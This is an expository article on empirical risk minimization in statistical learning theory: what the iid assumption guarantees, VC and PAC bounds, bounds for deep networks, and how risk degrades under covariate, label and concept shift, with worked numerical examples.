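# Empirical risk minimization and the iid assumption: what is guaranteed for perturbed or shifted data

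## What is empirical risk minimization, and what does it assume about the data?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is a rule for choosing a predictor from examples. Given a set of candidate predictors and data with known answers, the learner picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on that data or, more generally, has the lowest average loss. Most supervised machine learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer, follows this rule or an approximation to it. ERM is part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when conclusions from a sample hold for cases outside it. Its best-known guarantees assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (iid). Systems in use often receive data that violate this assumption, sometimes by accident and sometimes because somebody wants the system to fail, and it is then far from obvious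 how far the guarantees still apply.

### Inputs, labels, loss and risk

A predictor is a function f that assigns a label f(x) to every input x. If the input is an image, for example, the label could be the name of the object in it. When the labels are categories, the predictor is also called a classifier. We write y for the correct label of x, and assume that the pairs (x, y) are drawn from a probability distribution P, called the training distribution, which the learner does not know.

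The theory puts no restriction on the form of P. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) contrasts this with much of classical statistics, where the analyst first assumes a family of distributions and then estimates its parameters. P covers labels as well as inputs, so the same input can carry different labels on different occasions. This can happen because people make mistakes when they sort email into spam and not spam, or because categories overlap. For example, a height of 1.80 metres does not determine whether a person is a man or a woman.

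A machine that reads handwritten digits can serve as an example, once simplified enough for the arithmetic to be easy. Suppose that the only digits are 1 and 7, and that the scanner keeps a single fact about each image: whether there is a stroke across the top. Most 7s have the stroke and most 1s do not, but some people write a 1 with a flag, and the scanner misses the stroke on some faint 7s. Let P give these probabilities to the four possible cases:

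- a 1 without a stroke, 0.45
- a 1 with a stroke, 0.05
- a 7 with a stroke, 0.40
- a 7 without a stroke, 0.10

The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is the cost of predicting f(x) when the correct label is y. The simplest choice for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions a common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))². The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over pairs from P:

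R_P(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) from P

With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The obvious predictor for the digits, "7 if there is a stroke, otherwise 1", misclassifies 1s with a stroke and 7s without one, so its risk is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

No other predictor that uses only this one fact about the image does better. Among images with a stroke, 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%, are 7s; among those without, 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, are 1s. The predictor that gives each input its most probable label is called the Bayes classifier, and it has the lowest error rate of all possible functions. Its risk need not be zero, as the example shows. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf remark that learning would be trivial if we knew P, because we could write down the Bayes classifier from a formula. Without P, the learner cannot compute the Bayes classifier or the risk of any other predictor.

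What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ):

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose a training set of 20 images contains ten 1s without a stroke, one 1 with a stroke, eight 7s with a stroke and one 7 without. The four possible predictors compare as follows.

| Predictor | Errors on the 20 images | Empirical risk | Risk under P |
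|---|---|---|---|
| 7 if there is a stroke, otherwise 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 if there is a stroke, otherwise 7 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| always 1 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| always 7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The learner sees the third column and would like to know the fourth.

### The rule

The learner chooses a predictor from a set called the hypothesis class, H. In the example, H contains all four functions. For real images, the set of all functions is far too large to be useful, so H is restricted to a smaller set, such as the functions a neural network of a given design can compute. Restricting H can raise the lowest risk the learner can reach. If H contained only "always 1" and "always 7", no amount of data would bring the risk below 0.50, although the Bayes classifier reaches 0.15.

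ERM chooses a predictor f̂ in H with the lowest empirical risk:

f̂ = argmin R̂(f), over all f in H

On the 20 images, empirical risk minimization selects the first predictor in the table, which happens to be the right choice. However, that predictor's empirical risk, 0.10, underestimates its risk.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory of this rule in Moscow. They had drafted their main results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968; Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) supplied the proofs. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, finds the true beginnings of statistical learning theory in the 1968 note and observes that Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had learning algorithms in mind. Later writers tend to cite the compact statement of the rule in Vapnik's 1991 paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Vapnik complained there that the field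 had many algorithms and no clear account of what they were meant to achieve. He proposed to replace the risk, which nobody can evaluate, with the empirical risk, and then asked under what conditions, and how fast, the minimizer of the empirical risk comes close to minimizing the risk itself.

Many older statistical methods are also examples of ERM. Least squares is ERM with the squared error as the loss. Vapnik (1999) notes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable, is ERM with a logarithmic loss.

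Modern neural networks follow the rule only approximately. A network computes its output from a large number of adjustable weights w, and each setting of the weights is one predictor in H. The 0-1 loss is a poor guide to adjusting them. A minute change in one weight usually alters no prediction at all, so the number of errors stays flat and then jumps, and even for simple linear classifiers the search for the fewest training errors is intractable in general. Practitioners therefore use a smooth loss. The usual one is the cross-entropy, −ln p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Gradient descent then repeats the step

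w ← w − η ∇R̂(w)

which moves the weights a short distance, set by η, in the direction in which the average training loss falls fastest. In practice each step estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples.

A low smooth loss limits the number of training errors. If a network gives a wrong label the highest probability, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An average training loss of 0.05 therefore means that the network misclassifies at most about 7% of the training images. But the weights with the lowest cross-entropy are not necessarily those with the fewest errors, and gradient descent may not find the weights with the lowest cross-entropy.

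Vapnik's 1991 example was of this kind. A five-layer network learned to read zip-code digits from 9,709 training images by back-propagation, an efficient way of computing the gradient. It misread 5.1% of 2,007 test images, while people misread about 2.5%. Methods that also limited the predictor's complexity did better, with the lowest error rate at 3.3%, so plain ERM was not the best available choice even on an ordinary benchmark.

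### What "independent" and "identically distributed" demand

As a piece of arithmetic, ERM needs no assumption about the data. Anyone can compute an average loss on any collection of examples and look for the predictor that minimizes it. The assumption enters with the inference from a low empirical risk to a low risk. That inference starts from the law of large numbers: for a predictor fixed in advance, the average loss on n independent examples from P approaches the risk under P as n grows. (ERM fixes its predictor only after looking at the examples, which calls for a stronger result.)

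In Vapnik's model of learning, a generator draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a supervisor labels them according to a conditional distribution that is also fixed. Independence and a fixed distribution are separate assumptions, and data can violate either one without violating the other.

Independence means that, once P is known, no example gives any further information about another. This rules out near-repetitions in the training set, such as a thousand digits from one clerk, which reveal much less about how the public writes than one digit from each of a thousand people. It also rules them out in the test set, where they make the measured error rate look better supported than it is. The two sets must also be independent of each other, because if copies of training images turn up in the test set, a predictor that has merely memorized them will score well.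 Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider independence a safe assumption for a large collection of digits by many writers, but heavily violated in drug discovery. Laboratory tests of chemical compounds are expensive, so chemists label only a few, which they choose by hand. This also undermines the assumption that the data are identically distributed, because hand-picked compounds are unlikely to represent those the model will later be used on.

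"Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution. Within the training set, P must not drift between the first example and the last; the standard theory has no notion of time, and the order of the examples is irrelevant. The test distribution Q, which generates the examples the predictor receives in use, must be equally stable and must equal P. Inspecting the training set alone cannot confirm that Q = P. Even if the training set is an independent sample from P, the law of large numbers connects it only to the risk under P.

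### Why a benchmark meets the assumption and later use may not

Researchers can make the training and test sets match by shuffling one pool of labelled examples, setting part of it aside as the test set, and training on the rest. They then measure the error on the test set. Because chance alone decides where each example goes, the two sets do not differ systematically, even if the pool itself is unusual. Draws from a finite pool depend on one another very slightly, but this hardly matters when the pool is large. Shuffling does not remove dependence already in the pool. If one writer contributed fifty digits, for example, some will probably land in each set.

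The history of MNIST, for years the standard collection of handwritten digits, shows what happens when data are not shuffled before being split into training and test sets. The American standards institute NIST had issued a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high-school students, and the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to read. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, who built MNIST from these digits, explain in *The MNIST Database* that sensible conclusions from learning experiments require a result that does not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. So they mixed the two sources and made new training and test sets from the mixture. This made the iid assumption a good description of the benchmark without any change in the people who write digits.

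In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) list iid data as one reason for machine learning's successes, alongside large datasets, flexible models and fast computers, and say that people often ignore it. Some problems are iid because someone split a dataset into training and test sets. Engineers make others approximately iid by collecting training data that resembles the intended application, or by storing a game-playing agent's experiences and shuffling them before further training.

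None of these measures covers the data on which the predictor is later used. A random split only divides examples that already exist, so it can't include next year's inputs. Suppose the digit reader is now used in a country where half of all 1s have a flag stroke. Under Q, the probability of such a 1 is then 0.25, and the same predictor's error rate rises from 0.15 to 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Its empirical risk on the 20 training images is still 0.10.

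*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) notes that image datasets tend to contain clean, typical pictures, while people with phones take unusual ones. Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a leading vision model's only tag for it was "material". His family wasn't certain it was an apple either, but they could tell it was fruit. Attackers can break both halves of the iid assumption on purpose. They can alter a stop sign so that it no longer resembles anything in the training distribution, or they can break independence by finding one input that the model gets wrong and sending it repeatedly.

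### The warning about tiny violations

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, argued that machines often do badly on problems that break the iid assumption but look trivial to people. For example, a vision system may fail to recognize a cow because it is standing on a beach. A more dramatic case, in his view, is adversarial vulnerability, where someone searches for a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model confuse one traffic sign with another. He and his co-authors repeated the point in nearly the same words in 2021, attributing such errors to "tiny but targeted violations of the i.i.d. assumption". Both papers add that statistical learning is fine for anyone who only wants predictions in an iid setting, and both look to causal models for a remedy.

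They mean the identical-distribution part of the assumption, since the altered images do not come from the distribution that produced the training images. In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues write the quantity at stake as the expected loss under a second distribution, Q, and note that its distance from the empirical risk will depend on how far Q differs from the training distribution, P. The "tiny" change is small in the pixels of each image, but it may not be small as a change from P to Q. A guarantee that fails at the slightest change of distribution would be of little use outside a benchmark. One that weakens in proportion to the change might still be worth having, provided that somebody can say how large the change is.

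People often shorten the warning to "ERM is optimal only when the data are iid." This wording suggests two claims that need checking, namely that ERM finds the best predictor whenever the data are iid and that its guarantee fails completely as soon as they are not.

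## What does it guarantee when the data are independent and identically distributed?

With iid data, ERM will probably find a predictor whose risk is close to the lowest in the hypothesis class. The short proof shows where the argument uses independence, where it uses identical distribution, and how the guarantee depends on the number of examples and the size of the class.

### One predictor, fixed in advance

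Take a predictor f that somebody chose before looking at the data, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1, such as the 0-1 loss. Write Zᵢ for the loss of f on example i, so that the empirical risk R̂(f) is the average of Z₁, …, Zₙ. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits the probability that this average is far from the risk:

Pr( |R̂(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To see why, suppose that the average exceeds its expected value by ε or more. The deviations Zᵢ − E[Zᵢ] then add up to at least nε. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than

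exp(−snε) · E[ exp( s Σ (Zᵢ − E[Zᵢ]) ) ]

The exponential of a sum is a product, and independence makes the expectation of this product equal to the product of n separate expectations. Each is at most exp(s²/8), because Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The whole expression is therefore at most exp(−snε + ns²/8), and setting s = 4ε turns this into exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers averages that fall short by ε, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

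Independence keeps the average loss close to its expected value when n is large, even if the examples come from different distributions. In that case, however, the expected value is an average of n different expected losses, which may not be useful to know. If every example comes from P, each expected loss equals R_P(f), so the average loss estimates the error rate to expect on the next example from P.

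Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence, which is 0.0136 when n = 10,000. If a fixed model misclassifies 6% of a 10,000-image test set, we can be 95% confident that its risk is within about 1.4 percentage points of 6%, because an interval computed this way excludes the true risk for at most 5% of test sets. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

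### From one predictor to a whole class

This result does not apply directly to the predictor that ERM selects, because ERM uses the training data to select it. For example, if 1,000 predictors label examples by tossing coins, each has a risk of 0.5. But with a training set of ten examples, there is a 62% chance that at least one predictor labels them all correctly, and ERM would select such a predictor.

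The remedy is to require that empirical risk be close to risk for all predictors in the class at once, which is called uniform convergence. For a finite class of M predictors, the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

Pr( some f in H has |R̂(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²)

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap in the class is smaller than

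ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples, a million predictors and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 3.0 points. Going from one predictor to a million only about doubles the margin, because it depends on M through its logarithm. The guarantee holds however similar the predictors are, since the union bound does not need the M events to be independent.

Now let f* be the predictor in H with the lowest risk, and f̂ the one that ERM selects. If no gap exceeds ε, then

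R_P(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R_P(f*) + 2ε

The outer two steps use uniform convergence. The middle one holds because no predictor in the class, including f*, has a lower empirical risk than f̂. The excess risk is therefore at most twice the largest gap, or about 5.9 points in the example. Computer scientists call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with probability 1 − δ the learner's risk is within a stated distance of the lowest risk in the class.

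The bound has to hold for every possible P, so it is usually loose. For the digit reader, with four predictors and 20 images, it guarantees only that the gaps are below 36 points, while the true gaps were all 5 points.

### Infinite classes

Most classes used in practice are infinite, even one as simple as the straight lines that divide a plane in two, and ln M is then useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different ways a class can label a set of points, instead of counting its predictors. Two predictors that agree on every point of a sample have the same empirical risk there, so on any finite sample an infinite class behaves like a finite one. The risk still depends on inputs outside the sample, so the proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size n and counts the labellings that the class can produce on all 2n points. This comparison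 uses both independence and identical distribution, because swapping real examples for imaginary ones must not change any probability.

How fast the number of labellings grows depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. So d = 3 for lines in the plane. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of labellings of n ≥ d points by (en/d)^d. For lines and 100 points, that is fewer than 750,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable labellings.

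With this count in place of M, the bound that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 limits the largest gap, with probability 1 − δ, to

√( (8/n) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) )

The constants are large, so for d = 10 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 27 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 3.3 with a million. Later proofs removed the logarithm, reducing the bound to order √(d/n).

### No free lunch

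The iid assumption guarantees nothing useful unless the class is also restricted. Suppose there are 2n equally probable inputs, each given a fixed label by a coin toss. A training set of n examples contains at most n of these inputs, so the learner has not seen the labels of at least half of them. Any learner gets those labels wrong half the time on average, so its expected error rate is at least 1/4. Because this is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error rate of at least 1/4, even though the data are iid and a perfect predictor exists. This is one form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

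If a class has infinite VC dimension, such a set of 2n points exists for every n, and no amount of data gives a guarantee that holds for all distributions. Even a class with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension, as the functions sign(sin(wx)) with parameter w do.

For two-class problems, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if every ERM algorithm learns it, a standard result that Hanneke and Xu (2025) recall in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*. They also prove rates for a distribution that stays fixed as n grows, which is closer to practice than choosing a new worst case for each n. The expected excess risk of ERM then falls exponentially for a finite class, and faster than 1/√n for an infinite class with finite VC dimension. For a class with infinite VC dimension, it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

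### Is ERM the best learner for iid data?

ERM succeeds wherever success is possible, but it may need more examples than another learner. ERM is a proper learner, because it always returns a member of H. An improper learner may return a predictor from outside H, such as a majority vote among several members of H, as long as the predictor's risk is close to the lowest in H.

Whether it helps to allow predictors outside the class depends on τ, the risk of the best predictor in the class. The table gives the worst-case excess risk as a function of τ, omitting constants, lower-order terms and the part that depends on δ.

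| Lowest risk in the class | ERM | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|
| τ is a constant, such as 0.2 | √(d/n) | √(d/n) |
| τ is small but not zero | √(τ d ln(1/τ) / n) | √(τ d / n) |
| τ = 0 | d ln(n/d) / n | d / n |

If even the best predictor in the class makes a fair number of errors, no learner improves on ERM by more than a constant factor. If some predictor in the class makes no errors, ERM can need more data than an optimal learner by a logarithmic factor. In 2016, Steve Hanneke found a learner that avoids this extra factor, and later work showed that a majority vote among three ERM classifiers also avoids it.

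The middle row is based on a newer result from *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024), which proves that ERM and every other proper learner fall short there by a factor of √(ln(1/τ)). The paper's example has about d/τ inputs, all with the correct label +1, and a class whose predictors each output −1 on exactly d of them. A proper learner must therefore get d inputs wrong and can at best guess from the sample which ones are rarest, whereas an improper learner can output +1 everywhere. The factor is modest, about 2.1 if the best predictor errs 1% of the time.

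Hanneke and colleagues also built an improper learner that avoids most of this loss. It searches for two nearly optimal predictors that disagree on many inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so a substantial share of their errors is on those inputs, and the inputs on which they agree form an easier problem. The learner repeats this search several times, each time on the easier problem left by the previous round. It then trains one predictor for the inputs on which every pair agreed and another for the rest. For very small τ, its guarantee still had an extra logarithmic factor raised to the fifth power.

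In August 2026, *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) closed this gap as well, with a learner that matches the lower bound for every value of τ, up to a constant. The learner predicts the label of each new input from the labels of the training inputs, using a rule that generally corresponds to no member of H, and averages such predictions over training sets of increasing size. It uses ERM only in the last step, to choose the threshold that turns the averaged score into a label. The result has little practical use. The constant in the bound is 7 × 10⁸, so with d = 10 and 95% confidence the bound guarantees nothing below about nine billion examples, even if τ = 0. The rule also refers to a cube with a corner for each possible labelling of the sample, and no computer could go through all the corners for a sample of realistic size.

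When more is known about the data, other learners can outperform ERM by a wider margin. ERM needs on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case to bring the excess risk down to ε. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) assume that each input has only one possible label, as a detailed enough medical scan might. A learner can then memorize the labels it has seen and use ERM for all other inputs. If any two predictors in the class differ on at most K inputs, the number of examples this method needs grows roughly as 1/ε, so reducing the target excess risk by a factor of ten takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. But two different lines in a plane disagree on infinitely many points, and for classes like that the number of examples still grows as 1/ε².

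ERM is optimal for iid data only up to a constant factor, in the worst case, and when the best available predictor is itself fairly inaccurate.

### Bounds for large networks

The bounds above are usually uninformative for modern neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, shows that the VC dimension of a simple type of network with p weights is at most of order p log p. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.7 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With p in place of d, √(d/n) is about 15, or an error rate of 1,500%. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100% anyway.

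Better constants would not help much. As Ben-David and colleagues recall, deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. With ten possible labels assigned at random, every predictor has a risk of 90%, so the gap between training error and risk is about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class of predictors and the number of examples must allow for this case, so it also allows a gap of about 90 points on photographs with their true labels.

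One way out is to treat the predictors unequally. Before seeing the data, give each predictor f a weight π(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow f a share π(f)δ of the total failure probability. The union bound then yields a different margin for each predictor, in a form that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, count among the simplest generalization bounds:

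R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ( ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )

Equal weights of 1/M recover the bound for a finite class, except for a factor of 2 that appears there because that bound is two-sided. If the weight is 2^(−L) for a predictor described by a file of L bits, predictors with shorter descriptions get smaller margins. For a margin of 10 percentage points with 50,000 images, the file can be at most about 180 bytes, while the weights of ResNet-18 take up about 47 million bytes at the usual 32 bits each.

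Researchers have therefore either compressed networks drastically or added random noise to the weights and bounded the average error of the noisy networks. The second approach is called PAC-Bayes. The first useful error bound for a neural network, in 2017, was about 17% on MNIST, for a noisy network whose test error was about 2.5%. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) points out that a bound for a compressed or noisy network need not hold for the original network, which is the one people use.

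Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, deal with this by bounding the error of a simpler stand-in and adding a bound on how often the stand-in and the original disagree, measured on fresh unlabelled images. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train five extra networks, each without a different fifth of the data. On the omitted images, they test a nearest-neighbour rule that compares images by the extra network's last internal layer. They measure how often the rule errs and how often it disagrees with that network, and add these rates to the rate at which the extra network and the final one disagree on new images. For a larger network, ResNet-50, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2% on CIFAR-10, and allowances for chance bring the total to 12.4%.

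| Bound on the CIFAR-10 error rate | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the size of the weights | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Than and Phan's method, as run by Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 90.6% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed stand-in | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, stand-in trained on a random subset | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
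| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Held-out test on 10,000 images | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 6.4% |

(Göring and colleagues use 95% confidence, and the other rows 99%.)

The last row needs no theory of networks. Once training is over, the network is one fixed predictor, and if the test images played no part in training, M = 1 and the number of weights is irrelevant. The 6.4% is the highest error rate at which a test result this good would still have a probability of 1%, which is a slightly tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality gives. Bazinet and colleagues note that no tighter bound is possible for a simple count of errors. Bounds for deep networks have improved largely by becoming more like tests on held-out data. The stand-in behind Bazinet and colleagues' own best result, 17.4%, was trained on a random part of the training set and tested on the rest, and the omitted fifths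 serve as held-out data in the method of Göring and colleagues.

This guarantee holds only while the test set remains unused. If a team compares 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 images and reports the best, the union bound applies again and the 95% margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. If the team also builds new models in response to earlier test results, even the wider margin is not guaranteed, because the calculation assumes that the models were fixed before testing.

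It also matters where the held-out images come from. Göring and colleagues split ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the ImageNet collection of photographs, into labelled reference images and evaluation images. Both parts come from the new distribution, so the guarantee is an ordinary iid one, although they write that their certificate extends to distribution shift because it gives a useful bound on ImageNet-V2. For their best model, the margin is 5.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and 2.2 on ImageNet. They attribute the wider margin to the harder setting, but having 2,000 evaluation images instead of 10,000 would account for nearly all of the difference.

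For language models, the best recent bounds beat random guessing but remain loose. Finzi and colleagues give a typical case in which the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2, while guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is a unit of cross-entropy loss.) *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.6 bits for Gemma-2B, a small open model, compared with 18.0 for guessing.

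Bounds become much tighter if nearly all of the model was fixed before the data arrived. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They keep the judge's billions of weights fixed and train a tiny add-on, which in one configuration takes up 80 bits. With 10,000 examples, the formula above adds fewer than 6 percentage points for a description of that length. The bound needs no held-out data, so all the labelled examples can be used for training, which matters if safety labels are scarce. It covers one fixed model, with its settings and distribution of prompts, and has to be recomputed if any of these change.

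### Best in the class, approximately, and on average

Even where the guarantee is tight, "optimal" means only the best among the members of H. For example, if the four corners of a square are equally probable and each of two categories occupies a pair of opposite corners, ERM over straight lines always has an error rate of at least 25%.

With probability 1 − δ, ERM finds a predictor whose risk is within 2ε of the lowest in the class, but only if the learner minimizes the empirical risk exactly. If training stops at a predictor whose empirical risk is γ above the minimum, the same inequalities give a bound of 2ε + γ. For a neural network trained by gradient descent on a smooth loss, we usually don't know γ for the error count.

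Finally, risk is an average over P. The digit reader's rule has the lowest possible risk but still misreads every 1 with a stroke, which hardly affects the average because such digits are only 5% of the total under P. An attacker who sends only such digits raises the error rate to 100%, as does the attacker Goodfellow described, who repeats a single misread input.

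## What is left of the guarantee when the test distribution changes?

The guarantee for ERM concerns risk under P. If the test distribution Q differs from P, the predictor's mistakes may fall on inputs that have become more common, and the correct labels of some inputs may have changed. How much the risk can rise depends on the kind and size of the change and on what information the learner has about it.

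### Three kinds of shift

We can split the probability of an input and its label in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change but the labelling rule P(y | x) stays fixed. In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the inputs within each class, P(x | y), stay fixed. In concept shift, the labelling rule changes.

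These can look identical to somebody who sees only the inputs. Suppose an office that uses the digit reader notices that 65% of its images now have a stroke across the top, compared with 45% in training. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Covariate shift: the office has started sending many of the images without a stroke to another machine. The choice depends only on the stroke, so an image with a stroke is as likely to be a 7 as before.
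- Label shift: the forms now come from a district whose postcodes contain many 7s. People write each digit as they always did.
- Concept shift: the machine is now in the country where half of all 1s have a flag, so a stroke is weaker evidence of a 7.

| | Images with a stroke | 7s among all images | 7s among images with a stroke | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 45% | 50% | 89% | 15.0% |
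| Covariate shift | 65% | 64% | 89% | 13.6% |
| Label shift | 65% | 79% | 97% | 17.9% |
| Concept shift | 65% | 50% | 62% | 35.0% |

The error rates are for the predictor that ERM chose, "7 if there is a stroke, otherwise 1". Covariate shift happens to lower its error rate slightly. The categories of shift also overlap, because label shift changes P(y | x) whenever the input does not fully determine the label, as the fourth column shows.

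In all three cases, this predictor is still the best one that uses only the stroke. A higher error rate therefore does not prove that ERM chose badly, and risk under Q and excess risk under Q are separate questions. With a larger label shift, the choice would also be wrong. If 90% of the digits were 7s, the error rate would be 10% for "always 7" and 19% for the old predictor.

### Two elementary bounds

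The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For any loss between 0 and 1,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

For the 0-1 loss, the bound holds because the risk is the probability that f gets a pair (x, y) wrong, and the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). For other losses, the expected loss is the average, over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t, so the same argument applies at each threshold. Mohri, in *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, proves a similar bound by summing the absolute differences between P(x) and Q(x) over all inputs, which gives twice the total variation distance. Mohri then asks whether the bound is informative.

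The error rate can rise by the full total variation distance. In the country with the flagged 1s, a fifth of the probability moves from 1s without a stroke to 1s with a stroke, so TV(P, Q) = 0.20, and the error rate rises by exactly 20 points.

The other bound uses ratios. If no event is more than B times likelier under Q than under P, then

R_Q(f) ≤ B · R_P(f)

The proof is the same, with a ratio in place of a difference. This bound is better than the total variation bound when the predictor is very accurate under P. A predictor that never errs under P never errs under Q either, as long as B is finite. But if Q contains anything that is impossible under P, B is infinite, while the total variation distance may still be small. For example, if 1% of the test images come from a new kind of camera and nothing else has changed, B is infinite, but by the total variation bound the error rate can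 rise by at most one percentage point.

For ERM, the total variation bound also limits the excess risk under Q. Let g be the predictor in H with the lowest risk under Q, and let ε be the largest gap between empirical risk and risk under P. Then

R_Q(f̂) ≤ R_P(f̂) + TV ≤ R_P(g) + 2ε + TV ≤ R_Q(g) + 2ε + 2 TV

The middle step is the iid guarantee, and the other two steps apply the bound, once in each direction. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version with separate terms for changes in the inputs and in the labelling rule. So when Q differs from P, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the total variation distance between them, but the part that depends on the sample, 2ε, still shrinks as n grows.

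### The night images

Suppose an image classifier's training distribution contains 2% night images and 98% daytime images. The classifier misclassifies 60% of the night images and 0.8% of the daytime images. In use, half of the images are taken at night, but the distribution within each group is unchanged.

R_P(f) = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.008 ≈ 0.020

R_Q(f) = 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.008 = 0.304

The error rate rises from 2.0% to 30.4%, although neither the model nor any single image has changed. The event "the image was taken at night" has the largest difference in probability between P and Q, so TV(P, Q) = 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, and the first bound is 50.0%. Night images are 25 times as common as before, so B = 25 and the second bound is 49.6%.

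Both are well above 30.4%, but knowing only the average error under P is not enough to give a lower figure. A model that misclassified 99.2% of night images and no daytime ones would have the same 2.0% error rate in training, but a 49.6% error rate in use.

The error rates by day and by night are enough to calculate the rise in risk exactly. In the preprint *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, independent researcher Poudel (2026) considers data that alternate between two conditions, such as calm and crisis in financial markets. The rise in risk is the change in the share of crisis data multiplied by the difference between the two risks. In the day and night example, that is 0.48 × (0.60 − 0.008), or 28.4 percentage points. The formula is useful only if the future share is known. On 25 years of stock-index data, Poudel's penalty, computed from the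 share of crisis periods that later occurred, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual rise in loss. When estimated from the training data alone, it showed no significant correlation.

### A bound that unlabelled data can partly measure

Total variation distance is hard to measure. Two samples of photographs from the same distribution will usually have no image in common, so comparing the samples directly would make the distributions look completely different. The distance is also strict, since it counts changes that no predictor in the class could detect.

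Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore count only differences that matter to the hypothesis class. For two-class problems, they prove that every f in H satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ

The first term is the ordinary risk, which training data can estimate.

D compares the inputs under P and Q by how often two predictors in H disagree. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors, between the frequency of disagreement under P and the frequency under Q. In the paper, D appears as half of the "HΔH-divergence". It never exceeds the total variation distance, and it is much smaller if the predictors in H do not depend on whatever has changed.

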